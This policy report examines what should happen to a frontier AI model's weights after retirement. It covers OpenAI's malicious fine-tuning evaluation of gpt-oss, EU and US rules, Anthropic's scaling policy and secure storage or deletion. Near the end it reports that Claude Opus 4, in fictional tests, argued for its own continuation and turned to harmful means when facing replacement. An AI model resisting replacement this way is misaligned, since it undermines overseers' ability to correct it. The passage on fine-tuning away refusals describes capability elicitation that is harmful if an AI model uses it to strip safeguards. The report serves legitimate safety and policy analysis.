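OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model would reach "High" capability, a threshold in the company's safety rules. In biology, a model meets that threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, towards making a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

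For the first question, the team compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged below High. For the second, they compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### Biology results

| Test | What the model had to do | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Answer questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
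| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain why experiments from unpublished protocols went wrong | Worse | Significantly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek with web access.

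The Gryphon test shows why refusal rates are a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's published version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the malicious fine-tuning, the same model beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%, though it still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

### Hacking results

Malicious fine-tuning made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On five simulated networks where an attacker must chain several steps, all the models, including o3, scored zero unless the team gave them hints.

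Removing refusals accounted for some of the gains in biology, but it couldn't help with the hacking tasks, which the original gpt-oss had never refused. Web access also helped very little, because the altered model didn't try to search in 74% of its attempts and found useful information by searching in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

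Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws on their own computers could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live network probably couldn't do so without being detected.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model didn't reach High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

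### How reliable was the estimate?

"Worst case" here means the worst that one capable team achieved with the methods of 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also gave the model simple tools and didn't restore the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker who used better data or tools, restored those documents, or waited for better techniques might get more harmful capability from the same weights.

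Other choices probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. The team didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so it underestimated what attackers could already do with them. Most of the biology tests also relied on written questions, which may overstate how much a model helps in the laboratory.

The conclusion about High capability depends heavily on OpenAI's own judgement that o3 was below the threshold. If that judgement was wrong, a model that scores slightly lower than o3 could also be above the threshold. OpenAI had an interest in a result that let the release go ahead. SecureBio's part in the testing gives some protection against bias, as does feedback from outside groups such as METR, which evaluates AI models.

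Anyone can also test the estimate by downloading gpt-oss and trying to make it more dangerous than OpenAI did. If they succeed, the estimate was too low, but OpenAI can't take the weights back.

### Testing an old flagship in the same way

A developer is well placed to repeat this test on a model it has replaced because it has the weights, has usually improved its training methods since the model came out, and knows how customers used the model. Anthropic left open in 2025 whether Claude Opus 4 meets the weapons threshold, and testing the model under malicious fine-tuning could help settle that question.

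The developer would have to change some parts of OpenAI's test. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on text alone, but many flagship models can also examine images, so the test should include tasks such as interpreting a photograph of a failed experiment. It should also compare the old weights with current open-weight models, which are much better at hacking than those of 2025. Releasing old weights would therefore be less likely to advance the frontier, which was OpenAI's second question, than releasing them when they were new.

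Better elicitation could instead make the first question, about High capability, harder to pass, so the developer should leave a margin like the safety buffer Davidson and colleagues proposed.

Testing a model through malicious fine-tuning is itself risky because it produces a version with no refusals and extra skill in a dangerous field, which would be more useful to a thief than the original. OpenAI didn't publish its altered weights. A company that tests a retired model this way would have to guard the altered copy at least as well as the original, or delete it after testing.

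If the model fails, the developer could try to make it safer before publishing it. Wallace and colleagues suggest research into methods that stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. But these methods change the weights, so people who want the exact model they remember, or need it to repeat an experiment, might not get it.

### Reasons to publish an old model

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations signed in July 2026, makes a general case for open weights. The version on NVIDIA's page argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models, including NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run them. Their arguments still deserve an answer, but some of them apply better to old models than others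 do.

The argument that releasing weights gives customers control applies especially well to retired models. When xAI retired Grok 3, it redirected requests for that model to Grok 4.3 and charged Grok 4.3's prices. A business that had built a product around Grok 3 kept a working connection but got a different model, which might answer its customers differently. If xAI had published the weights as promised, the business could have kept running Grok 3 on hardware it owned or rented.

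Research is another good reason to release old weights. Scientists who studied a closed model can't repeat their experiments once the company retires it, and they usually can't examine its inner workings even while it is on sale. Published weights would let them do both. The model doesn't have to be among the best, because the researchers want to study that particular one.

The same is true of people who are attached to a model's style or personality. Publishing the weights would let some of them keep using the model, although few could run a large one at home. A company can also meet this demand by continuing to host the model itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 3, as long as it is willing to pay for the servers.

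The case for releasing old weights is weaker when the benefit depends on the model being competitive. A free model can put pressure on rivals' prices, attract developers or help a country's companies compete abroad, but only if people would choose it over the free models they already have. Grok 2.5 was well behind the leading Chinese models when its weights were released. An old flagship that people would still choose is also more likely to give attackers something they can't get from existing free models.

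The signatories also argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models is dangerous because attackers can breach them. An old model adds little to defence when better ones are available, though it may help organisations that can't send their data to an outside service.

Waiting to release an old model until open-weight models are better than it at biology and hacking would reduce the risk while preserving the model's most distinctive benefits. Researchers could still learn from it, and devoted users may still want it. Waiting would mainly hurt businesses that need a replacement on the day the model retires.

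### Reasons to withhold it

Even the letter's signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. Because the developer can't reverse publication, its decision to publish has to be right for every later year, whereas a developer that withholds weights can still release them later.

Publishing old weights can also expose design features that the company still uses. Rivals could copy them, and attackers could test attacks on the published model before trying them on its successor. A company can reduce both risks by waiting until its current models have little in common with the old one.

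Legal liability is a further deterrent, and xAI's licence for Grok 2.5 suggests what a company might fear. xAI offers the model without any warranty and limits its own total liability to $100. Users must clear any copyrights that other people hold in the material, and anyone who sues over the model's alleged infringement of intellectual property loses the licence, unless they are responding to a suit against them. Someone harmed by another person's misuse of the model never agreed to these terms, so the limit probably wouldn't stop that person from suing.

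Finally, a proper check is expensive, and an old model no longer brings in the revenue to pay for it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who would spend millions of dollars on computing alone, and a developer also has to pay for specialists and for guarding the altered copy. OpenAI could count this as a cost of launching a new product. For a retired model, the cheapest choices are to publish without thorough tests or to leave the weights in storage.

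## What do laws and company safety frameworks require after a model is replaced?

Whether a developer may spend less on guarding old weights depends on where it operates and what it has promised. The European Union has the most explicit rule, which requires developers to keep securing retired models unless they are inferior to one that anyone can download. American rules leave most of the choice to the developer. Anthropic's current framework contains a general promise to maintain its protections but no provision for retired models.

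### Security under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice, sets out how developers can meet the cybersecurity requirement.

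Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators assume a company following the Code complies with the Act, which reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, so it has to show in some other way that its security is adequate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules apply to new models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them a year later. The Act gives developers until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply.

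Commitment 6 of the Code, which deals with theft and leaks, requires a signatory to keep its security measures in place for a model "until its parameters [weights] are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Taking a model off sale does neither, so the duty continues after retirement. Anthropic has promised to preserve its old weights, which rules out deletion, so its duty could last as long as the company does.

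The duty to monitor a model ends earlier than the duty to secure it. While a model is on the market, signatories must gather information about what it can do and how people use it, for example through user feedback, bug bounties and checks of public forums. The Code's glossary defines this monitoring as ending when the model retires. After that, a developer must still guard the model but no longer has to look as hard for signs that it is more dangerous than anyone had thought. The developer must also keep tracking serious incidents. If someone steals the weights, it must send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of finding out.

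Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its measures should stop. Those attackers must at least include insiders and a criminal group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. That group is close to the outside attacker in RAND's SL3. Signatories can introduce their measures in stages as their models become more capable, but the Code has no provision for withdrawing them in stages as newer models overtake an older one.

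An appendix lists specific measures, including a register of every device and location that holds the weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and strong encryption in storage. A complete register would help with the forgotten copies RAND warned about.

However, this part of the appendix applies to "unreleased" weights and doesn't define the word. It more plausibly means "unpublished" than "not yet available to customers", because Commitment 6 requires security until the weights themselves are public. Under the second reading, the weights of every commercial model would lose these protections at launch. The Code also requires signatories to interpret its terms in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favours the first reading.

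### When is a model "inferior"?

Commitment 6 of the Code exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is the marginal risk argument in legal form, but the Code doesn't explain how to compare two models with different strengths.

| Model | Overall | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old closed model | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Open-weight model A | 65 | 55 | 60 |
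| Open-weight model B | 58 | 40 | 75 |

Suppose only model A is available. If "capabilities" means overall ability, the old model is exempt, even though a thief who wanted help with biology would gain 10 points by stealing it. If the open model has to be better in every dangerous field, the old model isn't exempt.

Once model B comes out, attackers can use A for hacking and B for biology, so they gain nothing by stealing the old model. But the stricter reading doesn't exempt the old model, because the Code requires a single model that beats it in both fields, and neither A nor B does. The stricter reading can therefore make a developer guard weights for longer than necessary, but that is a smaller mistake than exempting a model that is still the best available help with a weapon.

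The Code also sets a stricter comparison for deciding whether a signatory can skip some checks on a new model. The new model must be "similarly safe" to a model that has already passed those checks. It must score no higher than the old one, apart from a negligible margin of error, on tests of general capabilities and of the capabilities relevant to the particular risk. The signatory must also allow for uncertainty in the measurements.

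The security exemption mentions neither set of tests. The case for comparing each dangerous capability separately seems stronger, because Commitment 6 is meant to keep the risk from theft acceptable, and a model that is unusually good at biology could defeat that purpose even if it is bad at mathematics. The Code's endorsement of the precautionary principle also supports this reading. A company could still argue that the drafters left out the stricter comparison deliberately, since they knew how to include it.

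When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, three days after the EU rules began to apply, an open-weight model had already passed it by Epoch AI's overall scores. If overall scores are enough for the exemption, Anthropic had no duty under Commitment 6 to guard its new flagship. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted an exemption that could cover a company's best model on its first day.

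The Code is clearer about versions, since its glossary requires comparing a single version of one model with a single version of another. A developer may hold several versions of an old model, such as one for safety testing that has no refusals and another fine-tuned for a specialised job. A downloadable model might beat the commercial version but not the specialised one, so exempting the commercial version wouldn't exempt the specialised one.

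It is less clear how much effort a developer must put into eliciting the models' capabilities before comparing them. For its main safety tests, the Code requires at least as much elicitation as the relevant attackers could manage. Applying that standard here would mean fine-tuning both the old model and the open model it is compared with, which takes far more work than looking up their published scores.

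A developer can apply the exemption without anyone's approval. A signatory that relies on the "similarly safe" rule must justify this in its report to the AI Office, but the Code has no such requirement for the security exemption. The developer must keep track of its key decisions about risk and show them to the AI Office on request, so a regulator could question an exemption afterwards. By then, staff might already have copied the weights to less secure machines.

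The exemption could also lapse, because it depends on how the models currently compare. A new fine-tuning technique might improve the old model more than its open rival. The developer would then have to protect the old weights again, including any copies it had stopped tracking.

### Leaving the EU rules altogether

An old model might also no longer be one the EU rules are meant to cover. In a statement published with the European Commission text, the experts who chaired the drafting point out that the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They drafted the chapter assuming it would bind only about 5 to 15 companies. Since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, they asked the Commission to consider raising it and to create a quick way for developers to contest the presumption.

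Without such changes, the presumption continues to apply as a model ages, because the amount of computing used to train it never falls. The changes would let a developer argue that its retired model is too far behind the frontier to pose a systemic risk.

The chairs have good reason to want a narrower scope, since full assessments of hundreds of ordinary models would use up regulators' time for little benefit. For stolen weights, though, distance from the frontier is the wrong measure because the frontier includes closed models that attackers can't get. The exemption in Commitment 6 instead compares the old model only with downloadable ones.

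### When a developer must reassess an old model

Before selling a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update this report at least every six months, but only for models that are among its most capable on the market. A superseded model can drop out of that group while customers are still using it, and a retired model is no longer on the market. Even a leading model doesn't need the regular update if its capabilities and behaviour haven't changed since the last update.

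Updates prompted by new information have no such limit. A signatory must revise the report on any model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the original justification. The Code's examples include a serious incident involving the model or a similar one, access to new tools, and advances in testing that cast doubt on the earlier results.

If researchers discovered a cheap way to make models from 2025 much better at planning laboratory work, the developer of a retired 2025 model would plausibly have to reassess it, even though it had no customers. But a company that no longer monitors the model might not notice the discovery or realise that it applied. The Code requires companies to keep a model's technical documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on sale, so the information needed for a reassessment should still exist.

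Some companies will have a practical reason to keep track of a retired model's risks, because the model can serve as the "safe reference" that lets them skip checks on a new one. If a company later finds that the old model was more dangerous than it thought, it has six months to find another reference or complete the checks it skipped.

### An export control that moved with open models

The United States briefly had a rule that also compared closed models with published ones, but by training compute rather than capabilities. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and added model weights to the list of controlled technology as ECCN 4E091. The new entry covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold.

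The rule didn't control published weights or the weights of any closed model trained with less computing than the most heavily trained published model. The threshold could therefore rise over time. If one company published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, another could freely export an old closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. Controls on old weights would have lapsed without anyone testing what the weights could do.

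Training compute has a large advantage over capability as a measure because it gives each model a single number, which avoids arguments about which fields matter. But it is a poor guide to danger because newer models often achieve more with less compute. An open model could be better than an old closed one at everything, and the old model would still remain under control if the open one had used less training compute.

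The opposite mistake would be more serious. If a company published an enormous but badly trained model, the controls would exempt every closed model trained with less computing power, including some much better at hacking.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Keeping the rule would have helped only partly with old weights, because an export control mainly restricts where a company may send its weights and gives the company little reason to improve the security of a copy stored domestically.

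### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework has to describe how the developer secures "unreleased" model weights against theft and tampering. Like the EU appendix, the law doesn't define "unreleased." The word describes the weights rather than the model, so the requirement probably covers a closed model's weights even after the company has sold access to the model or retired it.

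The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, however. A developer could comply by publishing a framework that gives retired models weak protection and then following it. If it promised strong protection and provided less, it would break the law and could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

California also requires less reporting of thefts than the EU does. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The theft of a retired model might therefore stay secret while officials could still warn likely targets or try to recover the copy.

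New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to have cybersecurity protections for frontier models within their control, which would have covered stored weights whether or not customers could still use the model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Wherever the Act now follows SB 53's wording, it has the same uncertainty about "unreleased" weights.

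President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 calling for a framework for testing advanced models before release. Officials presented the framework to AI companies on 4 August. Participation is voluntary, and the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, according to Forlini (2026).

Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. The government would have 30 days to review a model before release. During the review, employees' access would be limited, the model would be stored in a high-security environment, and detailed logs would be kept.

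The framework leaves out open-weight models and places no restrictions on them after release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models after the recent controversy over Chinese ones. However, Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

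For old closed models, the timing of the review matters more than this exclusion. The security measures that Axios describes apply before release, so they don't cover models that have already been replaced, and the framework gives companies no guidance on how to guard retired weights.

### Anthropic's current policy

Companies' own frameworks could cover what the laws leave out, although a company can rewrite its framework at any time. The laws also influence what the frameworks contain. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53.

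Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, paired each capability threshold with safeguards that the company had to put in place once a model reached it. Version 3, a complete rewrite from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued. Version 3 no longer defines future safety levels by lists of controls, but it still uses "ASL-3" for the protections on Anthropic's existing models.

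Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. For models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. It may change the details, but the protections are to remain at least as robust over time.

A higher threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole would probably need security close to RAND's SL4 for such models, but it promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3. After Anthropic retires such a model, it could therefore store the weights under weaker protection than it recommends for the industry.

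Under the policy's reporting rules, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic can add other models, including retired ones, but doesn't have to.

Under the policy, Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies' systems already create. If the risk across the industry is high and this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with a role in choosing the board. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

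If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it. A rival that found a cheap and secure way to store old weights could therefore lead Anthropic to protect its own better.

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reviewed version 3 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomes the Risk Reports because they make the company more transparent, but points out that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report. GovAI prefers honesty about a company's limits to promises the company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. The reliance on self-reporting is a bigger problem for retired models, because the reports don't have to mention them.

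The table compares the rules detailed enough to answer the main questions about old weights. "No provision" means the text neither includes nor excludes the case.

| Rules | What triggers protection | Models no longer served | What permits a downgrade | Do other developers' releases count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Status as a model with systemic risk | Covered until the weights are public or deleted | Being inferior to a downloadable model | Yes, if downloadable |
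| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Training with at least 10²⁶ operations | Covered while the weights stayed unpublished | A published model trained with more computing | Yes, if published |
| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Probably covered, as "unreleased" weights | No provision | No provision |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Ability to help people make weapons, among other thresholds | No provision | No provision | Yes, when Anthropic weighs its share of the overall risk |

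### Other developers' frameworks

The other large developers' 2025 frameworks differed in how they defined what they were trying to prevent. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for stronger security once a model reached High capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended a security level, based on RAND's scale, for each of its critical capability levels. Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, so its test took into account from the start the tools attackers already had. xAI aimed for security that would stop motivated attackers without state backing.

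OpenAI's version had an unusually detailed clause about rivals. If another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements in that field. It first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

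Such a clause could apply to old weights, since a dangerous open-weight release is an obvious example of a system without comparable safeguards. It is stricter than the EU exemption in that OpenAI would still have had to do more than its rival, while a developer under the Code can stop guarding an inferior model completely. It is looser in that the rival's system didn't have to be better than OpenAI's own model, or even downloadable.

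Google DeepMind wrote that its measures would protect society only if other developers took similar ones. That is true of a capability that many companies' models have, but less so of one that only a single closed model has, because that company's security may be all that keeps the capability from attackers.

These frameworks change quickly, so the 2025 texts are only a rough guide to what the companies do now. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A retired model may stay in storage through dozens of revisions, and each one could change the model's protection.

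### Claude Opus 4 after retirement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its first under the new policy, came out in February, while Opus 4 was still on sale. It covers all the company's models and describes controls against the theft of weights as part of the ASL-3 protections. It rates the risk that these models will help people produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible.

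The next report came out in August and covered Anthropic's position as of 15 July, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had retired Opus 4 on 15 June, so the policy no longer required the company to assess it, unless a cloud partner was still offering the model and this counted as public deployment.

The more natural reading of Anthropic's policy is that Opus 4 should keep its ASL-3 security after it leaves the reports. The policy uses "ASL-3" for protections that Anthropic maintains for "existing AI models", and a model in storage still exists. Anthropic could reply that the policy is about decisions to develop and deploy models, and that storing a model is neither developing nor deploying it. But its recommendations to the industry name weight theft as a danger alongside misuse of the service, and a thief can steal weights from storage.

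If Anthropic nevertheless moved the weights to a less secure system, the policy would commit it either to keep its practices in line with the protections described in its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy changes. Anthropic should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. These commitments are the closest the policy comes to a procedure for lowering a model's security, and Anthropic decides which changes are noteworthy.

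Anthropic could defend the move with new tests showing that Opus 4 never reached the weapons threshold, a possibility it left open in 2025. It could also argue that open-weight models had made stealing Opus 4 pointless. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust might not have to approve that argument, because they approve Risk Reports, which no longer cover Opus 4.

Anthropic's earlier reasoning suggests that retiring Opus 4 removed much of the danger, because users can't jailbreak a model that nobody serves. In May 2025, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, not just those working for a state. It explained in its changelog that its weapons scenario involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, was more likely to lead to this than a theft.

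That is a good reason to stop paying for classifiers and bug bounties on Opus 4, but not to relax the security of its weights, since theft is now the main route to misuse. A thief could also publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model, which is the situation that concerned Anthropic.

Many of the controls that Anthropic planned for ASL-3 in 2024 suit a stored model well. They included granting only temporary access to weights, requiring a justification each time, monitoring who used that access, and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. Few people need access to a retired model's weights, so an unexpected request would be easier to spot than one for a model in daily use.

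The EU Code would have a similar effect. Opus 4 was on the market before August 2025, so Anthropic has until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act. From then on, Commitment 6 would require the company to guard the weights unless the exemption applied. Opus 4 is probably already inferior to an open-weight model in overall scores and hacking, but there is still no comparison in biology. If the exemption requires an open model to be better in every dangerous field, Anthropic would need that comparison before it could stop guarding the weights.

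## How can a retired model be stored, deleted or handed over?

Once a model has no customers, its developer can move the weights to offline storage or delete them, though deletion works only if the developer finds every copy. Anthropic has ruled out deletion in all but extreme cases, so it has to guard a growing archive that earns very little. If the company failed, someone else would have to take over the archive.

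### Why a retired model is easier to guard

A live model has to answer customers over the internet at any hour, usually from many servers. RAND says this need for constant availability makes the weights hard to isolate. In 2024 it thought off-the-shelf products and standard methods couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. At SL5, its highest security level, RAND wants developers to keep weights on a completely isolated network except for production use, an exception that a retired model doesn't need.

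Fewer people also need access to a retired model. At SL3, RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights through a channel with limited output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of the experts it interviewed wanted total access cut to the low tens, while others thought this impractical or unjustified. They disagreed mostly about lost productivity, which matters much less for a model that nobody is developing or selling.

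Offline storage blocks most remote attacks, but insiders and burglars remain a danger. A 2.8-terabyte model such as Kimi K3 fits on one ordinary hard drive, which a person could carry out in a bag, and limits on outgoing data wouldn't slow the theft. RAND cites a 2007 press report of masked thieves raiding a data centre in Chicago, and another report that the Stuxnet worm entered Iran's nuclear facilities through hacked suppliers.

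### Moving the weights offline

RAND's measures for weights in general suggest how a developer could retire a model securely:

1. List every copy, including backups, compressed versions, snapshots from training and variants made for safety tests. RAND's SL2 standard allows for copies that nobody has tracked, such as one a researcher put on another server, and calls for regular searches if the company can't prevent them.
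2. Recall the copies that cloud partners hold. This step may have to wait until the last partner stops offering the model.
3. Encrypt the weights and record a digital fingerprint of the file, which changes if any part of the file does.
4. Split the decryption key among several people.
5. Put the encrypted file on physical media in guarded storage.
6. Test retrieval by loading the model on an isolated machine and comparing its answers with saved ones.
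7. Delete the leftover copies, then log every later visit to the stored ones.

The developer should run the retrieval test before the deletion, in case the stored file is faulty. The fingerprint can show that the file hasn't changed, but the model also needs the right software to run, which may be hard to find ten years later. The developer should therefore store the software with the weights, repeat the test from time to time, and replace the storage media before they wear out.

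At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for the strongest protection, restricts the enclaves that hold weights to a single facility. It also requires encrypted physical media for any transfer between enclaves that is too large for its bandwidth limits. One site is easier to guard than two, but a fire there could destroy the only copy. An encrypted second copy at another site would reduce that risk without helping a thief much, provided the key is stored separately.

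### Splitting the key

RAND's SL5 standard forbids any backup method for recovering an encryption key, so losing the key means losing the data. This suits a company whose main concern is theft, but a company that has promised to preserve its models would break that promise if it lost a single key.

Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, reduces both risks. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by a random amount, say 4, at each step. Three people each receive one point on the line: 11 at step one, 15 at step two and 19 at step three. Any two of them can redraw the line and find its starting value, but one point alone is consistent with many starting values. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. To require three people instead of two,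 the developer uses a curve that can only be redrawn from three points.

The best number of shares to require depends on whether loss or theft is more likely. In this invented example, five people each hold one share. Over some period, each person has a 10% chance of losing it and a 5% chance of having it stolen, independently of the others.

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance of losing the key | Chance that thieves can rebuild it |
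|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three shares makes both chances small. The real risks would be higher if the five people worked in the same office or kept their shares on the same kind of device, because one event could affect several shares. But a thief with the key would still need the encrypted file.

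Splitting the weights themselves would be less secure. RAND warns that a thief might get dangerous capabilities from only part of a model, perhaps a quarter of the weights in some designs.

### What storage costs

Storage media cost far less than security staff. At an assumed $50 per terabyte, three copies of a 2.8-terabyte model would cost $420. RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people at SL3, or 5% of the company's headcount if that is larger, and about 100 people at SL4. At an assumed $300,000 per person, two dozen people would cost $7.2 million a year.

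A developer that is still operating already needs a security team to protect its current models, so an offline archive adds little cost beyond a secure room and some staff time. If the developer closes, the archive loses that team, and whoever takes over the archive has to pay separately to protect it.

### Deleting a model for good

An ordinary delete command usually removes only the computer's record of where a file is, and the contents can survive until new data overwrites them. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes between clearing a device with its normal commands, purging it so that even a laboratory can't recover the data, and destroying it. Overwriting can miss data on solid-state drives, which have spare areas that ordinary commands can't reach. If the weights were encrypted before being written to the drive, the developer can instead destroy every copy of the key, which makes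 the file unreadable.

All these methods depend on finding the copies or their keys. Suppose a developer has made 50 unencrypted copies of a model and has a 98% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds them all is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Backups are easy to overlook, and some backup systems block early deletion to protect against ransomware. To confirm that a partner has deleted its copies, the developer has to rely on an audit or the partner's word. Encrypting every copy from the start, with keys under central control, would make later deletion much more reliable.

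Deleting only the original model would leave most of the danger in place if fine-tuned versions remain, since these often consist of the old weights with small changes. A distilled model has its own weights but may have some of the same abilities, which the developer would have to test for. The EU Code's duty to guard a model ends once its weights are "securely deleted", a phrase that is easier to apply to exact copies than to fine-tuned or distilled versions. If deletion had to cover every model derived from the old one, a developer might have to delete its current product.

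The law may also forbid deletion. In American federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information. Judges can penalise parties that lose it, and reserve the harshest penalties for those that meant to deprive their opponents of evidence. In a dispute over whether a model had memorised copyrighted books, for example, experts might need the weights to repeat any tests. The duty to preserve them could last for years, although an encrypted offline copy might satisfy it.

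Regulators can also require a developer to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete models it had developed using its customers' photos. A developer told both to keep a model and to delete it would probably need a court to decide which demand takes priority.

### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

When Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve its publicly released models, it included those it would use significantly inside the company from then on. It gave four reasons:

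- **Behaviour when facing replacement.** In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to harmful ones when the scenario left no others. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make such behaviour less likely.
- **Users.** Some people find a particular model more useful or appealing than its successors.
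- **Research.** Scientists can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- **Model welfare.** Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this its most speculative reason.

Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and keeps the transcripts with its analysis. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were mostly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then introduced both, though it doesn't promise to act on every preference.

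Offline storage would serve some of these aims better than others. A stored model could still be revived, which is the main requirement of the welfare argument, and researchers could study the weights on an isolated machine. But users gain nothing from a model that is kept offline. It is also uncertain whether the promise would influence what later models do in such situations.

Simon Willison, quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, is entirely in favour of archiving weights but dismisses Anthropic's two reasons that involve a model's own interests as "bizarre science fiction". Research and users' needs may therefore be enough to justify keeping weights.

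In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom takes the welfare argument seriously but objects to the argument about behaviour. He thinks a company shouldn't deploy an AI model if it has to adopt policies to avoid provoking the model. This is a good reason not to release such a model, but it is a less persuasive objection to a cheap precaution for models that already exist.

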